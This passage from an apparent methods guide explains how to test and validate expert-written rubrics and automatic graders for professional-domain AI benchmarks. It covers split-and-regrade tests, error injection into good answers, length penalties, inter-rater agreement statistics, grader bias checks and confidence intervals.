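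Several of these break the PRBench rules for writing criteria. But a rubric can be hackable or low-signal even when each criterion looks fine on its own, so the team has to grade whole responses to find these problems.

One version of the list, which has nine faults, includes miscalibrated weighting. To test for it, the team calculates the score of a response that fails the core requirement but meets all the others. On the Arvenian tax rubric, a response that omits the notice can still score 0.60.

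Experts and models tend to make different mistakes when they write rubrics. Qi and colleagues found that 63% of human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of model-written ones. The model-written rubrics were more often subjective (87% against 53%) and non-atomic (60% against 26%). These percentages are rough because they appear to come from just 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics. One likely reason for the rigidity is that experts write down the answer they would give themselves, so a response that takes a different but sound approach loses points.

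Looking for these faults by hand is slow, so Dixit and Hosseini had language models do it on three medical benchmarks. In HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians, GPT-5.4 labelled 65.4% of the criteria misaligned or rigid and 29.6% non-atomic. These rates are hard to trust because the models disagreed. Across five models, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations with low-signal rubrics ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. Chance-corrected agreement on where each fault occurred averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

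Models agreed far better (0.74 to 0.88) when they graded responses against the criteria, so applying a criterion is evidently easier for them than judging whether it is a good one. A team can use a model's list of faults to decide which criteria its experts should reread first, but the number of faults listed is a poor estimate of the actual number.

### Splitting criteria and regrading

Even a genuine fault may not affect scores much. Dixit and Hosseini measured the effect of one fault, bundling several requirements into a single criterion, with a test they call split-and-regrade:

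1. Find the criteria that contain a list, which HealthBench Professional introduces with "at least one of the following" or "all of the following".
2. Turn each entry in the list into its own criterion and divide the points equally among them.
3. Leave the responses and the rest of the rubric unchanged.
4. Have the same grader mark the same responses against the old and new rubrics, and compare the scores.

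Suppose the Arvenian worker's rubric gives 6 points for naming at least one of three sources of help: legal aid, a trade union or the labour inspectorate. A response that names only the union earns all 6. After the split, each source is worth 2 points, so the same response earns 2. Criteria that require the whole list, and criteria that carry penalties, change in the other direction:

| Criterion with three entries | Entries met | Points before | Points after |
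|---|---|---|---|
| +6 for at least one | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| +6 for all | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| −6 for at least one | 1 | −6 | −2 |

These opposite predictions make the test convincing, because if the grader had just become stricter between the two runs, scores would have fallen for both kinds of reward.

In HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" lists lowered the mean score on conversations with those lists by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on which models answered and graded. Splitting the "all" lists raised the mean score on conversations with those lists by 18.9 points. The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller, because many conversations have neither kind of list and the two effects partly cancel. When every list was split, the scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another.

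The six models ranked in the same order under both graders. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model and used fewer conversations, two models that were 0.3 points apart changed places under one grader. A buyer comparing models on the same rubric can therefore mostly ignore bundling, unless the scores are nearly tied. Bundling matters more for a claim that a model has passed a fixed mark.

MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 mental health conversations, showed the reversal for penalties. Penalties make up 53% of its "at least one" lists, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting all the lists raised most models' scores, by up to 1.8 points.

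Dixit and Hosseini advise builders to write the parts of a bundled requirement as separate criteria. This is good advice when every part matters, as with the four steps in PRBench's rubric for the bank, but not for the sources of help if the worker needs only one of them. They acknowledge that the rubric's author may have intended "at least one". Their test measures how many points depend on whether all parts are required or just one, but an expert still has to make that choice. They did not run such a test on the other seven faults, so how much those faults change scores is still unknown.

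### Adding an error to a good answer

A more direct way to test a rubric is to damage a good answer and see whether its score falls. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI o3's answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a set of online clinical cases.

The test began with 13 types of clinical error. Two models decided which types could apply to each answer, since a dosage error, for example, is only possible in an answer that mentions a drug. Another model added one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Software then checked the size of the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present, could plausibly affect the patient's care and read naturally. The benchmark's usual grader then marked the original and edited answers against the benchmark's rubric. In one pair, the original answer suggested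 acetaminophen or ibuprofen for pain from a child's ear infection, and the edited version suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

To check whether such errors matter, 12 reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of the pairs. They may have been inclined to say yes because they saw each change highlighted and none of the pairs contained a harmless edit. Still, they agreed unanimously that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change diagnosis or management.

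The paired measure gives 1 when the original scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the damaged version scores higher, then averages over the pairs. A rubric that always detects the error gets 1, and one that never detects it gets 0.5, the same as choosing between the two versions at random.

| Benchmark | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.60 |
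| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.54 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.52 |

Adding an error to a response should rarely raise its score, so most of the rises are probably grading noise. When Farrow and colleagues had the same grader mark the HealthBench pairs again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of them. Noise must also cause some of the falls, so subtracting the rises from the falls gives a fairer estimate of how often the rubrics caught the error. By that estimate, they caught it in about 20% of pairs on HealthBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional.

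The results also varied greatly by type of error. This table covers nine of the 13 types on HealthBench. The third column gives the share of cases in which no criterion written for that question dealt with the altered content.

| Error added | Score fell | No relevant criterion | Reviews saying it could change care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an urgent patient to wait | 73% | 24% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 45% | 94% |
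| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 57% | 47% | 94% |
| Sending a non-urgent patient to emergency care | 47% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaving out an essential step | 34% | 35% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 41% | 78% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 72% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 95% | 50% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 16% | 88% | 100% |

Some of these misses are due to the grader. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the score fell in 30.8% of them with GPT-4.1 as the grader and in 39.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with all three graders that Farrow and colleagues tried, the most common outcome was an unchanged score, and none of the graders was much better than chance at catching wrong thresholds.

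### Why unforeseen errors go unseen

A response that recommends a hundred times the safe dose of paracetamol still meets the criterion "Recommends paracetamol". The criterion "Limits paracetamol to 4 grams a day" gives the grader a number to check the response against, so the grader doesn't need to know any pharmacology.

Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions. They compared a general rubric used for every question with two kinds of model-written rubric, one broad and one full of facts about the question. The choice of grader mattered a great deal with the general rubric and much less with the most specific one. When they deleted the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubrics, the paired measure on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

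A specific criterion helps only if it concerns the fact that is wrong. On HealthBench, the paired measure was 0.61 for criteria about the altered content, 0.54 for general criteria shared by many questions, and 0.51, hardly better than chance, for specific criteria about something else. For the same reason, longer rubrics aren't necessarily better. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their paired measure was no higher because irrelevant criteria broke ties in both directions.

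Experts can anticipate some errors. A doctor writing a rubric about chest pain will think of the patient who should go to hospital now, so a response that tells that patient to wait will usually lose points. But the doctor can't list every number a response might get wrong, or every study it might invent. The settlement advice to the Arvenian worker is an error of this kind. Writing a criterion for it is easy once someone has seen it, but the next response may contain a different error. So a high rubric score is evidence that a response includes what the experts asked for, but much weaker evidence that the rest of it is safe.

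### Targeted criteria and fact checks

One remedy is to tell the grader which kinds of error to look for. Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each of their 13 error types and tested these on some of the HealthBench pairs. With the new criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the unnecessary emergency referrals and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. That is a large improvement, but the test was generous because the criteria described exactly the types of error the researchers had added. The grader also often flagged real evidence as invented, especially studies published after its training data ended, so a criterion for invented evidence would penalise responses for citing up-to-date research.

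The other remedy is to check a response against outside sources, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the error. Farrow and colleagues used a program that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each and checks whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The program picked out the added error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubrics had missed.

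However, it also flagged claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those were false alarms or real mistakes by o3. If a benchmark gave zero to every response with a flagged claim, more than half of the originals would fail, perhaps wrongly. For now, such a program is more useful for choosing which claims an expert should check than for deducting points. It also helps little with omissions, because a missing warning leaves no claim to look up.

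A team can run a small version of the error test. Its experts take 50 good responses and add one serious error to each without consulting the rubric. If the score doesn't fall and the error was foreseeable, they add a criterion for it. They should then repeat the test on items they haven't revised, or they will learn only that the new criteria catch the errors that prompted them. Experts can also look for errors nobody foresaw by reading a random sample of high-scoring responses without the rubric and noting anything they would not let a client see. The team should report the share of responses with such problems next to the benchmark score.

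### Length and length adjustment

Extra remarks can earn points under an additive rubric, so benchmark builders worry that long answers have an unfair advantage. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six automatic graders, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But three sets of answers that averaged about 230 characters scored 0.875, while three sets more than twice as long scored 0.868. Within a question, the longer answers probably scored higher because they also covered more of the criteria. These answers were very short, though, and a medical reply of 4,000 characters has far more room for padding.

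HealthBench Professional adjusts for length directly. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

A 4,400-character answer that scores 0.60 therefore drops to 0.53. KMed-31B's answers averaged about that length, so the adjustment lowered its score by roughly 7 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 3,100 characters, and its score fell by about 3 points. The adjusted scores were 43.1 for KMed-31B and 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between them widened from about 12 points to 16.

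The formula also rewards brevity regardless of the answer's quality. A blank response would gain almost 6 points, or nearly 16 at the higher rate that *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses for HealthBench Hard. A short, dangerous answer would also gain points. Zhao and colleagues prevent this in their own length adjustment by keeping the score at zero for any response with a safety-critical error. A simpler safeguard is to deduct points for excess length but never add them for brevity.

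Developers can tune a system to the length adjustment. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical multi-agent system whose developers set a target length, cutting its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. If the shorter answers still met the same criteria, the adjustment alone would raise the score by 4.7 points. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, but those below 2,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.47, against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because they dropped content that the rubrics required.

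Errors may also be harder to spot in longer answers. Farrow and colleagues found that graders caught added errors slightly less often in longer answers (correlation −0.16). A length penalty doesn't correct this, because it deducts the same number of points whether the extra text is harmless or wrong.

Before choosing a length penalty, a team can test whether its rubric rewards padding by adding true but irrelevant sentences to some good answers and scoring them again. For the worker who needs to know her deadline, the padding could be a history of Arvenian employment law. If the scores rise, the team should first rewrite the criteria that the padding satisfied. It can then ask professionals to choose between the short and long versions and, if a penalty is still needed, set it to match their preferences.

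## Checking experts and automatic graders

Even a well-tested rubric gives wrong scores if the grader misapplies it. Teams test an automatic grader by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts, so they have to check the experts first. If two lawyers often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, a grader's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the grader is right.

### Preparing the experts

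A licence to practise doesn't show that someone can grade, because grading means applying a rubric as written, even where the expert would have worded a criterion differently. *Xpertbench* tests candidates for both kinds of skill, with an exam in their field followed by a trial task under the real instructions. A senior expert reviews the trial task. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, tested candidates on attention to detail and handling ambiguity as well as on their subject.

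The experts then need to practise using the rubric, for example by grading the same 20 responses alone, comparing verdicts and explaining their reasons. This often reveals that a criterion can be read in two ways. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) had this problem. It contains 718 conversations in which a user is in a suicidal or self-harm crisis, and three clinicians graded the replies in a sample of them. On criteria about recognising the user's distress, two clinicians gave the same verdict only 75% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the seven kinds of criterion. One such criterion might require that a reply "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt". Some replies imply this by asking whether the user is safe but never state it, and the clinicians had no instructions on whether that counts. On criteria about crisis resources, where they only had to look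 for specific content, two clinicians agreed 90% of the time.

Once the experts agree on how to interpret the criterion, the team should write that interpretation into it so that the automatic grader and future experts can use it too. The experts should then grade a fresh set of responses to see whether agreement has improved.

Experts shouldn't know which model wrote a response, because they may have opinions about the company behind it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate language models, hid the model's identity, the study condition and the automatic grader's scores from the raters. Hiding the grader's scores matters most here, because an expert who sees "met" with a plausible reason beside it will tend to go along, and the team will then mistake that for independent agreement. A team should also delete any sentence where a model names itself, and shuffle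 the order of the responses.

Having two experts grade each response can reveal disagreements, and a third expert can settle them by majority. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%, so after the third expert the money is usually better spent on more items. Extra experts don't help with a mistake they all make, such as misreading a badly worded criterion.

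Comparing a grader with a single expert also can't show whether the grader is too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four automatic graders approved more responses than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The evidence that the graders were too lenient was weaker when they were compared with the other clinician. A comparison with only one clinician would have reflected that clinician's own strictness as much as the graders' leniency.

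### Measuring agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of verdicts on which two raters match. It is easy to understand, but two raters who mark nearly everything "met" will match most of the time even if neither reads the responses. Two other measures, *Cohen's kappa* and *Gwet's AC1*, correct for this with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement, and the difference can be enormous. Suppose two lawyers each give 100 verdicts on the same responses:

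| | Lawyer B: met | Lawyer B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: met | 90 | 5 |
| Lawyer A: not met | 5 | 0 |

The two lawyers agree on 90 of 100 verdicts, so exact agreement is 0.90. Kappa compares this with the agreement expected if each lawyer gave verdicts at random but kept to their usual rate of "met" verdicts. Each says "met" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their actual agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

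AC1 is based on the assumption that when verdicts are this lopsided, most of the cases were easy and the lawyers seldom had to guess. Its chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, where 0.95 is the average share of "met" verdicts, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. If the 90 matching verdicts had been split evenly between "met" and "not met", chance agreement would be 0.50 by either method, and both measures would be 0.80.

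This happens with real data too. On DistressBench's criteria against moralising, which about 90% of replies met, the clinicians agreed on 86% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.21 and an AC1 of 0.83. On crisis resources, where 64% of verdicts were "met", kappa was 0.77 and AC1 was 0.81. Someone who read only the kappas would wrongly conclude that clinicians can hardly tell whether a reply moralises.

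Rein and colleagues consider AC1 the more faithful summary when verdicts are lopsided, and *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, uses it for the same reason. But the low kappa reflects a real problem. The two lawyers marked ten responses "not met" between them and never picked the same one, so the table gives no evidence that they can recognise a failure. AC1 hides this problem. A grader that marked every response "met" without reading it would match either lawyer 95% of the time. Its AC1 would be 0.95, higher than the lawyers' 0.89 with each other, while its kappa would be zero.

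So a team should report both measures and print the table of counts, which shows readers how often the raters agreed on the rarer verdict. That is the verdict that matters for a criterion about a dangerous drug dose. If the sample has few dangerous responses, the team can create more by inserting serious errors into good answers.

### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77% of their verdicts were "met". Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. If that were true of every case, kappa would be about 0.36 and AC1 about 0.65.

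Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the variation by treating each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and dividing the variance of these numbers into three parts:

| Part | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others on everything |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular response, how a particular physician reacted to it, and chance |

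The 81.8% residual includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, though Borgohain and Mariathas come close to treating it all as disagreement when they describe it as noise. Their model has no term for the response, so if one response mentions the emergency signs and another doesn't, the difference between them counts as residual even if two physicians agree perfectly about both.

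The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement between physicians. When 22.5% of pairs split, disagreement within pairs contributes a variance of half that, about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. That is around 62% of the total, including the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Subtracting that 2.4% leaves about 60 of the 82 points as disagreement over particular responses. The other 22 or so are differences that both physicians saw.

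The small share for physicians suggests that dropping harsh graders would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual pass rates, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty was clearly more contentious than another. The criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians split, although the data contain only 34 different criteria.

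Missing information made more difference. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation involved:

| Conversation | Physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of a split in the last row are 2.55 times those in the first. A likely explanation is that physicians who know the evidence is divided can agree that a response should say so. But when a message about a headache doesn't give the patient's age, one physician may picture a student and another a pensioner, and so grade the same advice differently.

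This is another reason for items to state every fact that would change the verdict. If an item leaves one out on purpose, a criterion such as "Asks how suddenly the headache began" gives both physicians the same thing to look for. Asking a third physician to list what they had to assume while grading is an easy way to find missing facts.

But better items won't remove most of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, and nobody has yet added the missing facts to these conversations and had them graded again. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case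 twice, so we can't tell from the data how large this effect is. A team can measure it by mixing a few responses that each expert has already graded into that expert's later work, some weeks after the first grading.

### How automatic graders compare with experts

Akyürek and colleagues tested three possible graders before choosing one for PRBench, their set of legal and financial tasks. They had two experts and each grader mark every criterion for responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. They then compared each grader's marks with each expert's and averaged the two results.

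| Grader | Kappa with an expert | Macro-F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

*Macro-F1* gives equal weight to how well a grader reproduces the expert's "met" verdicts and how well it reproduces the "not met" ones. Two of the graders match an expert slightly better than a second expert does by kappa and slightly worse by macro-F1, but these differences are too small to mean much. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

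The comparison is fair because it pairs each grader with one expert at a time, just as it pairs experts with each other. But it shows only that the grader disagrees with experts about as often as they disagree with each other, which is an easy standard to meet if experts often disagree.

ProfBench is a harder test of the same idea. When Wang and colleagues had two more experts re-mark 1,127 verdicts, the experts agreed almost completely (a kappa of 0.91, in a version for more than two raters). This may be because many of the criteria ask whether a report states a particular fact. Yet the best of more than 40 grader configurations reached a macro-F1 of only 0.79, which is about the same as on PRBench but well short of expert level when experts agree this closely. The graders date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a grader that "matches experts" on one benchmark may not do so on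 another.

An imperfect grader can still produce good scores, because many random errors cancel out over thousands of verdicts. The grader that Wang and colleagues chose scored each of three models within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the score from the experts' verdicts. Errors that all go the same way don't cancel, as happened with safety ratings in *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of nutrition questions in Indonesian. Its two automatic graders came close to the experts on factual accuracy and completeness. On safety, however, GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 4.92 where the experts gave 3.78, and its kappa with their combined rating was 0.13. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also too generous on safety, by 0.58 points. The experts disagreed with each other about safety, so *IndoNutriQA* recommends treating that part of its rubric as unvalidated.

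Automatic graders can be too strict on safety as well as too lenient. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that deal with patients, found that its group of automatic graders scored clinical safety almost a point lower than clinicians did. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to check the direction of the errors on its own benchmark. It has to check each category of criterion separately, because good agreement on accuracy can hide poor agreement on safety.

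Agreement between automatic graders is a poor substitute for checking them against human judgments. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewording rubrics for clarity, without using human verdicts, made graders agree more with one another but not with people. Repeating a grader's run also tests only its consistency, not its accuracy. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of ProfBench criteria when it graded them repeatedly.

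### Why a consensus label makes a grader look better

Many teams combine their experts' verdicts into a consensus label and measure how well the grader agrees with it. They then compare that figure with the agreement between two experts and conclude that the grader does better, although the two figures aren't comparable.

Suppose three experts and a grader each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. The grader is as accurate as the experts, so it also agrees with each of them 82% of the time.

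The majority of the three experts is right 97.2% of the time, more often than any one of them, because it is right when all three are right (0.729) or exactly two are (0.243). The grader matches this majority 88% of the time, when both are right (0.972 × 0.9 = 0.875) or both are wrong (0.028 × 0.1 = 0.003). Two experts match each other only 82% of the time, so the grader seems to beat them by six points, although it is no more accurate than any of them.

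Even a worse grader can pass this test. One that is right only 85% of the time matches the majority 83% of the time, which looks better than the experts' 82%. If the team compared it with individual experts instead, it would match them 78% of the time, and the team would see that it falls short.

In DistressBench, clinicians agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.64. The benchmark's three automatic graders, which vote on each criterion, reached 0.73 against individual clinicians and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority. The graders were the same in both comparisons, so the higher figure came from comparing them with the majority. Comparing 0.73 with 0.64 also favors the graders, because a vote among three graders cancels out some of their mistakes, while each clinician worked alone. Rein and colleagues point this out and don't conclude that the graders are more expert than the clinicians.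 *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, also warns about comparing a grader with averaged expert ratings.

The simplest fair comparison, used by Akyürek and colleagues, pits one grader against one expert at a time. A team with four experts can also take the majority label of three and check whether the grader or the fourth expert matches it more often, repeating this with each expert left out in turn. The consensus label is still useful for choosing between two graders, since both are measured against the same reference.

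### Graders that favour some models

An automatic grader may score responses from its own company's models too generously, perhaps because they share a style. This bias can change which model ranks first, and the grader's average agreement with experts won't reveal it. To measure it, Wang and colleagues took responses from three models and, for each model, subtracted the share of criteria that the experts marked "met" from the share that the grader marked "met". The gap between the highest and lowest of the three differences shows how unevenly the grader scores the models.

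| Grader | OpenAI's o3 | xAI's Grok 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.0 | −5.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −0.7 | −2.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, chosen settings | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

All four graders come from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 graded all three models leniently, which would inflate their scores but barely affect their ranking. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave o3 an advantage of about five points over the other two models, which could easily determine which model ranks first. GPT-4.1-nano graded o3, also an OpenAI model, more strictly than the other two.

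The figures don't prove that graders favour their own company's models. Other companies' graders, including Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, also overrated o3 the most, so its writing style may raise its scores with graders in general. Neither Grok 4 nor DeepSeek R1 overrated its own responses the most. To isolate favouritism, a team would need to check whether OpenAI's graders overrate o3 by more than other companies' graders do.

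Each difference in the table is based on roughly 1,200 verdicts, so an even-handed grader that disagreed with the experts on a fifth of them could show a gap of about two points by chance. The small differences between the best graders therefore mean little. More reasoning seemed to make the problem slightly worse. The gap grew between low and high effort for six of seven OpenAI graders, and for GPT-5-nano it rose from 1.8 to 5.0 points.

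Wang and colleagues ranked the graders by macro-F1 minus this gap. They chose OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style, and low effort for the rest. It tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro for first place, and grading the test set cost $0.70 instead of $41.46. They picked those settings after seeing the results on the same data, so the grader's true performance is probably a little lower.

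Few teams run checks like these. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used automatic graders. Eight used what the review classes as calibration, such as swapping the order of two responses or testing whether a grader favours its own responses. To depend less on any one model, 18 combined several verdicts. OpenAI's models did some or all of the grading in 90 studies. The remedies the review describes include hiding which model wrote a response, controlling for response length, and combining verdicts from several graders. Combining verdicts helps most when the graders come from different companies.

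### Showing the grader an expert's marking

A clear criterion can still leave open how strictly to apply it. In the Arvenian home sale, a response might tell the client to "check whether any notices are required". A tax adviser would mark the criterion about filing the notice as not met, but an automatic grader might mark it as met. Showing the grader an example is one way to convey the adviser's standard.

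*Xpertbench* gives its automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an example marked by experts for every task it grades. The experts mark a response by GPT-5 without knowing which model wrote it, giving a verdict and a reason for each criterion, and senior experts check their work. The grader then receives the task, the rubric and the marked response, and applies the same standard to another model's response.

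To test the method, *Xpertbench* compared the grader's preferences between responses with the experts', and subtracted the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement. The result was 52%, higher than for graders that saw no example. If there were no ties, the grader agreed with the experts 76% of the time and disagreed 24% of the time. With that much disagreement, the grader could easily rank two models in the wrong order when they are close.

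The method takes so much expert time that only 245 of the 1,346 tasks have a marked example. Every example is a GPT-5 response, so the grader may also give lower scores to sound answers that take a different approach from GPT-5's. The 52% doesn't rule this out, but a team could test for it by preparing examples from two models and checking whether scores depend on which model's examples the grader sees. There is at least no sign that the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores its own answers too highly, since it came last of the 14 models tested.

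### Approving a grader and rechecking it

A team can put all this together before it publishes any scores:

1. Select about 100 items that cover every category of criterion. Collect responses from strong and weak models made by several companies, and add some responses with known dangerous errors.
2. Have three trained experts grade every response separately, without knowing which model wrote it or what any grader decided.
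3. Calculate how well the experts agree in each category. Where they agree poorly, rewrite the criteria and have the experts grade again before testing any grader.
4. Set the limits for approval in advance. For example, the grader's agreement with individual experts may be at most three points below the experts' agreement with each other, it must catch 95% of the dangerous errors, and it may not favour any company's models by more than three points.
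5. Choose the grader and its instructions using half of the items, then measure its performance on the other half.
6. Read the cases in which all three experts disagree with the grader, since these are the likeliest to be its mistakes.
7. Approve the grader only for the categories in which it meets the limits, and have experts grade the rest.
8. Record the exact model version, instructions and settings, and save every response that the grader marks.

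The fifth step guards against choosing a grader that did well only by chance. Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 candidate graders, and the best group had a kappa of 0.732 on the items they used to choose it. When they repeated the choice while holding out one item at a time, kappa on the held-out items was 0.726. The drop was small here, but it could be larger with fewer items. The best group's lead over the second-best was also too small to distinguish from chance.

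An automatic grader needs to be checked again when the wording of its instructions changes, just as it does when its model changes. *Rubricon* tested four models on ProfBench's expert verdicts with two sets of instructions and found that one set generally gave better agreement with the experts.

The grading model will eventually change, because companies retire old models. Rein and colleagues wanted to rescore their results with the runner-up group of graders but couldn't, because four of the 15 candidate graders were no longer available. They instead used another group that had no model in common with the original. The ranking of 25 models hardly changed, and the top five stayed in the same order. But the new graders were stricter, and scores fell by 0.045 on average. The median model dropped from 0.714 to 0.666, so a hospital that required 0.70 would have accepted it under the old graders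 but not the new ones.

When a grading model changes, the team should run the new one on the experts' 100 items and hold it to the same limits. If it passes, the team should use it to regrade the saved responses of every model on the leaderboard and publish the results under a new version number. If the company no longer offers the old grader and nobody saved the responses, old and new scores can't go in the same table.

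## Comparing models with each other and with professionals

Suppose model A scores 0.62 on 600 Arvenian tax questions and model B scores 0.60. A's lead could be due to chance. Another 600 questions might have suited B better. Language models' outputs are partly random, so either model might score differently on the same questions a second time. Another approved grader might have preferred B's answers. A team should estimate how much each of these matters before it concludes that one model is better, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

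### How precise one score is

If model A's mean score is 0.62 and its scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.30 / √n, where n is the number of items. With 600 items the margin is ±0.024, so A's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.596 to 0.644. With 50 items the margin is ±0.083, which widens the range to 0.54 to 0.70.

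Resampling the items, or *bootstrapping*, gives nearly the same interval. A program draws 600 items at random from the 600, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers this unnecessary for a simple average but useful when the scoring or sampling is complicated.

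Both methods go wrong if the program treats related items as independent. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 bookkeeping tasks, 16 in each of ten simulated companies. The paper resamples single tasks and reports an interval of 52.7% to 60.2% for the top model, Claude Fable 5, which met 56.4% of the criteria. But tasks in the same company share files and accounting policies, so a model that misreads one policy may fail several tasks. If scores within a company had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Resampling whole companies or passages corrects this, although ten companies are too few to do it well.

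These intervals describe how accurately a model would answer questions similar to those in the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes this from accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, which has a narrower interval. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence about similar questions remains inconclusive. A buyer whose clients will ask new questions needs the wider interval.

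Running each item several times reduces the uncertainty from the model's random choices but not from the choice of items. Model A's variance is 0.30² = 0.09. Suppose 0.06 of it comes from some items being harder than others and 0.03 from random differences between answers. Four runs per item cut the 0.03 to 0.0075, and the interval shrinks from ±0.024 to ±0.021. The same number of runs spread over 2,400 different items would shrink it to ±0.012. But experts have to write new items, while extra runs need only computing, so extra runs are often a team's only option. Repeated answers, like variants of one case, aren't independent items, so the team should average the runs for each item before calculating the interval.

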